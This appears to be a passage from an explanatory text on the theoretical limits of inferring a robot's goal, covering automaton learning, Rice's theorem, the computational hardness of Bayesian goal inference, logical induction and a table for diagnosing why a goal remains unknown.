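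RSA, a widely used form of encryption that has resisted attack for decades, has a short decryption rule for anyone who has the key. Kearns and Valiant showed that a finite automaton of moderate size can do the essential part of the decryption if each example includes some extra information that doesn't weaken the code. A fast method for learning automata from random examples would therefore break RSA, even if its predictions were only slightly better than a coin toss and its hypothesis could take any form that is quick to use. So an observer could watch a robot follow a short, fixed rule for years and predict its turns no better than by guessing.

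Asking questions can help a great deal. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares several types of question. With a *membership query*, the learner picks an input and finds out how the machine responds. With an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete description of the machine, and a teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample. Angluin's L* method uses both.

For example, a robot might hear any number of bells and silences before each trip. It keeps a count of the bells that restarts after every third one, and it goes to B if the count is at two and to A otherwise.

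1. The observer tests some very short histories. The robot goes to A after nothing, after one silence and after one bell, so the observer proposes that it always goes to A.
2. The teacher rejects this and gives a counterexample. After two bells, the robot goes to B.
3. The observer now tests what one more bell does to each history. After nothing, one more bell leads to A. After one bell, one more leads to B. These two histories must have left the robot in different states, although it went to A after both.
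4. Two bells lead to a third state. Three bells give the same results as none, with or without one more bell, and silences make no difference. The observer proposes a machine with three states that starts again after the third bell, and the teacher confirms it.

Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Kearns and Valiant point out that, if their cryptographic assumptions hold, this bound proves that a learner who can ask about chosen inputs has more power than one who can only watch.

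An observer can put membership queries to the robot by restarting it and choosing what it hears. Usually no teacher is available to answer the equivalence queries, but the observer can instead watch randomly chosen trips until one contradicts the proposed description. If 300 trips in a row agree with the description, the observer can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong about fewer than one trip in a hundred.

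That is a weaker guarantee than a teacher's answer. Suppose the robot goes to B only after one particular sequence of 20 signals, each a bell or a silence, and otherwise goes to A. If every sequence is equally likely, "it always goes to A" is wrong about once in a million trips, so 300 random trips will almost certainly agree with it. Choosing the sequences doesn't help much, because an observer who doesn't know which one matters will try about half a million on average before finding it. A description can be this accurate and still be wrong about the one trip that worries the observer.

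For more complicated machines, even choosing the inputs may not help. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* repeats Kearns and Valiant's argument with a form of encryption that stays secure even when an attacker can get chosen messages decrypted. The result covers machines such as automata that can move back and forth over their input and combinations of several ordinary automata. Unless the encryption can be broken, no fast method can learn to predict all of them, whatever inputs the learner tries.

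### Reading the program

An observer who has the robot's program no longer has to guess at hidden states, but may still be unable to work out what the program does. Some properties of a program depend only on what it does, not on how it is written. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly report, for every program, whether it has that property.

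"Behaves optimally for the goal of reaching A" is such a property. Two programs that produce the same policy are either both optimal or both not. Some programs are optimal, such as one that walks straight to A, and others aren't, such as one that stands still. The theorem doesn't cover a goal that every program serves equally well, such as a reward of zero everywhere, but an observer learns nothing from attributing that goal.

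A robot version of the proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a checker can tell, for any robot program, whether it is optimal for the goal of going to A on every trip. For any other program P, we can write a robot program that runs one more step of P before each trip. The robot goes to A while P is still running, and to B on every trip once P has stopped.

This robot is optimal if and only if P never stops. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that. The observer can run the robot's program and watch. If P stops after a billion steps, the observer will eventually find out that the robot isn't optimal. But if P never stops, the observer will keep seeing trips to A, and no number of them will confirm the goal.

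Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. It doesn't make any particular robot's goal unknowable, and the observer usually has only one program to deal with. If that program is "three steps east, two steps north, stop", anybody with the floor plan can see that it is optimal for A. For any single program, either "always say yes" or "always say no" is a procedure that gives the correct answer, but as with the procedure that always answers "A" at the fork, an observer who has the right one may not know that it is right. To know, the observer needs a proof, which is easy to find for many programs, particularly if the designers wrote the program to make it easy to find.

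A particular observer can still meet a particular program whose goal it can't determine. Suppose P searches for a contradiction in the observer's own axioms, checking one possible proof before each trip and stopping if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the robot will go to A forever. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms can't prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic and a program can list the axioms. So this observer can never prove that the robot will always go to A. A second observer reading the same program, with the same axioms plus one stating that the first observer's axioms are consistent, can prove it in a few lines.

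### Finite robots in known buildings

These proofs rely on programs that can use unlimited memory. A real robot has a fixed amount, and if the building is also finite and the observer knows how it works, a procedure exists that always gives the answer.

The corridor and its rooms have ten positions in total. A robot with one byte of memory has 256 internal states, so there are 2,560 combinations of state and position. If its next move depends only on these, it must repeat a combination within 2,560 steps, and from then on it follows the same loop forever. An observer who has simulated that many steps knows whether the robot ever reaches A.

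To check whether the robot's moves are optimal, the observer works out the shortest route to A from each position and compares the moves with it. If floors are slippery or the robot sometimes chooses by tossing a coin, the observer instead solves a finite set of equations for the robot's average reward from each combination and compares it with the best possible average. The same check works for every goal on the list. More than one goal may pass, but the observer will know which ones do.

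Rice's theorem does not make a real robot's goal undecidable. Every robot built so far has finite memory, so a procedure that checks all its possible internal states would eventually finish. But a robot with a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ such states, and no observer could wait for the procedure to go through them. A proof can sometimes avoid checking them all, just as nobody needs to simulate the five-step program to see where it ends. Without such a shortcut, the observer cannot settle the goal because the computation would take too long.

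### What goal inference costs

Inferring a robot's goal by Bayes' rule takes very little computation when the robot is heading for exactly one of three rooms. The computation grows much faster with the number of possible goals if the robot can have several at once. Three possible goals give eight combinations, and thirty give over a billion.

*How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2010) analyses this version of Baker and colleagues' inverse planning, and *Intentional communication* (Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2011) sets out the problem and the results. The observer starts with a network that records how goals, actions and situations affect one another's probabilities, and a sequence of observed actions and situations. The observer must then find the most probable combination of goals, or report that none is plausible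 if every combination has zero probability.

Without further restrictions, this problem is *NP-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. Most computer scientists believe there isn't one. But Blokpoel and colleagues also found two conditions under which an observer can solve the problem fairly quickly. One is that there are few candidate goals. The running time may grow very quickly as goals are added, but it grows only moderately with everything else, such as the length of the record.

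The other condition is that the most probable combination has a high probability, p. This helps, for example, a search that decides on one errand at a time. If the search can calculate the total probability of each partial combination, it can drop all those with a total below p. At most 1/p then remain at each stage, so only one remains if p is 0.6, and up to a hundred may remain if p is 0.01.

The observer most needs this second condition when the behaviour is ambiguous, but it helps least then because p is low. The observer also doesn't know p before doing the inference. A sensible compromise is to spend a fixed time searching for a combination with probability above ½, and to answer "?" if the search finds none. *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014) returns to the question of how people infer goals so quickly.

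Van Rooij and colleagues extended the analysis to systems that communicate. In their model, a sender acts partly to get something done and partly to tell a receiver something. They asked which quantities must stay small for the sender and receiver to each do their part efficiently.

| What stays small | Receiver's task | Sender's task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Intractable | Intractable |
| Number of goals the sender wants to convey | Intractable | Intractable |
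| Ambiguity of the signal (1 − p) | Intractable | Intractable |
| Number of goals to convey, and number of other goals | Tractable | Intractable |
| Ambiguity, and number of other goals | Tractable | Intractable |
| Number of goals to convey, number of other goals, and number of actions | Tractable | Tractable |

Surprisingly, a clear signal isn't enough for the receiver to work out the sender's goal. Suppose the robot flashes its light to tell a cleaner to go first, but it may also be running any of thirty errands, some of which involve flashing the light. To work out how probable "go first" is, the cleaner has to consider every combination of errands. If the robot stops its other work before it signals, a clear signal is enough. The sender's job is harder because it must choose a sequence of actions and predict how the receiver will interpret it. Van Rooij and colleagues leave open whether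 a sender could do this with few actions, few other goals and little ambiguity.

These results concern exact answers, but an observer might be content with an approximate one. Van Rooij and colleagues conjecture that approximation doesn't avoid the problem, since many NP-hard problems are also hard to approximate. They argue that when simulations seem to show that Bayesian inference is easy to approximate, the finding can hold only for inputs with some helpful special property. That seems right, but NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which an observer may never meet. For example, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method could deal with twenty possible goals because each agent had only one of them, not a combination.

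### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

The observer may have to act before a calculation finishes, for example by deciding whether to leave a door unlocked tonight. A probability for the answer would help, but standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the observer already knows everything that follows logically from what they know. If the observer has the program of a robot that follows fixed rules, and knows everything the robot will encounter, they must assign "it will go to A on trip 1,000" a probability of 0 or 1, even if working out which would take a century.

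*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard for reasoners who haven't finished reasoning. It uses an imaginary market in which every statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. The reasoner's probability for a statement on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A slower process keeps proving theorems and adding them to the record. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trader who uses a polynomial-time strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices.

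Suppose the robot goes to A on every trip, and each trip has its own proof, but each proof takes much longer to find than the last. Suppose also that on each day n, the market prices the statement "it goes to A on trip n" at 50 cents. A trader who notices the pattern buys a share, waits until it pays $1, and then buys another. Each share earns 50 cents, so if the price stayed there, the trader's profits would grow without limit. The day-n price for trip n must therefore approach $1 as n grows, although the proof for trip n may not arrive until years later. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this by saying that a logical inductor outpaces the deductive process it relies on.

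Each day, their algorithm takes a growing list of traders, gives each a limited budget and finds prices at which the traders as a group can't make more than a tiny profit, whatever turns out to be true. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper on the same work, proves that the probabilities eventually settle down and don't contradict one another. A statement's probability ends up at 1 if the axioms prove it, at 0 if they disprove it, and strictly in between if they can do neither.

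The robot that searches for a contradiction in the observer's axioms is a good test. If the axioms are true, they can neither prove nor disprove that the robot will always go to A. A logical inductor's probability that it will go to A on trip n approaches 1 as n grows, because the axioms can prove each trip by checking that no contradiction has turned up yet. But the probability that it will *always* go to A stays below 1. These beliefs seem reasonable for this observer, since it can plan for tomorrow's trip with confidence without claiming to know the goal.

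The main weakness is that all these guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor would still satisfy the definition if someone replaced its first thousand days of prices with nonsense, so the price on day 100 has no guarantee. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. *Logical Induction* compares it with Solomonoff's uncomputable ideal of prediction, not with practical methods of inference. For a bounded observer, the main lesson is that there can be a principled way to assign a probability to a conclusion it hasn't derived. The observer still has to estimate that probability by a faster method, such as checking how often similar calculations have come out one way.

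### Diagnosing an unknown goal

When the observer's procedure returns "?" or gives two goals about the same probability, the observer has to work out why, because more computing would help with some causes but not others.

| Why the goal isn't known | Sign | More data | New tests | New assumptions | More computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis | Every goal on the list predicts the behaviour badly, perhaps worse than guessing | Can expose the gap and suggest a goal | Same as data | Yes, by adding the right goal | Only if it searches for new goals |
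| Too little data | Several goals fit well but predict different behaviour later | Yes | Yes, often faster | Can favour one goal, but may be wrong | No |
| Unknown planner | The best goal changes when the assumed planner changes | Sometimes | Sometimes, but never for a fully reversed planner | Yes | No |
| Equivalent goals | The goals predict the same behaviour in every situation | No | No | Only to choose one by convention | No |
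| Undecidability | No method is sure to finish, and no proof is available | Can refute the goal, but not confirm it | Same as data | Yes, such as a new axiom or a memory limit | Only if an answer happens to turn up |
| Cost | A method is sure to finish, but not within the budget | Yes, if it rules out many goals | Yes, if a test gives the answer directly | Yes, if they shorten the list | Yes, if the shortfall is small |

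An undecidable problem is easy to confuse with one that takes too long to solve, because in both cases the observer sees a program that is still running. But if the problem is only slow to solve, the observer can calculate how long the method would take at worst.

When the corridor robot is three steps east of where it started, goals A and B are about equally probable. Both goals fit all three moves well, so there is no sign that the list of goals is missing anything. They predict different turns at the fork, so the problem is too little data. If the observer's camera covers the fork, two more steps in the same direction will raise the probability of one room to 0.988.

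If the camera can't see the fork, the observer might read the robot's memory instead and find the destination encrypted with a 128-bit key. Trying every key at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. The search is finite, but even a much faster computer wouldn't make it practical. If the camera were moved one step along the corridor, the observer wouldn't need the key.

Suppose the robot goes into A. Rewards that differ only in scale represent the same goal, so the observer can ignore the difference. The reversed planner whose goal is to avoid A also still fits the robot's behaviour, and that difference matters to anyone who might repair the robot. An observer who has good reason to assume that this robot plans forwards can conclude that its goal is A. Without that assumption, the observer can predict where the robot will go next time, but can't tell whether its goal is to reach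 A or to avoid it.
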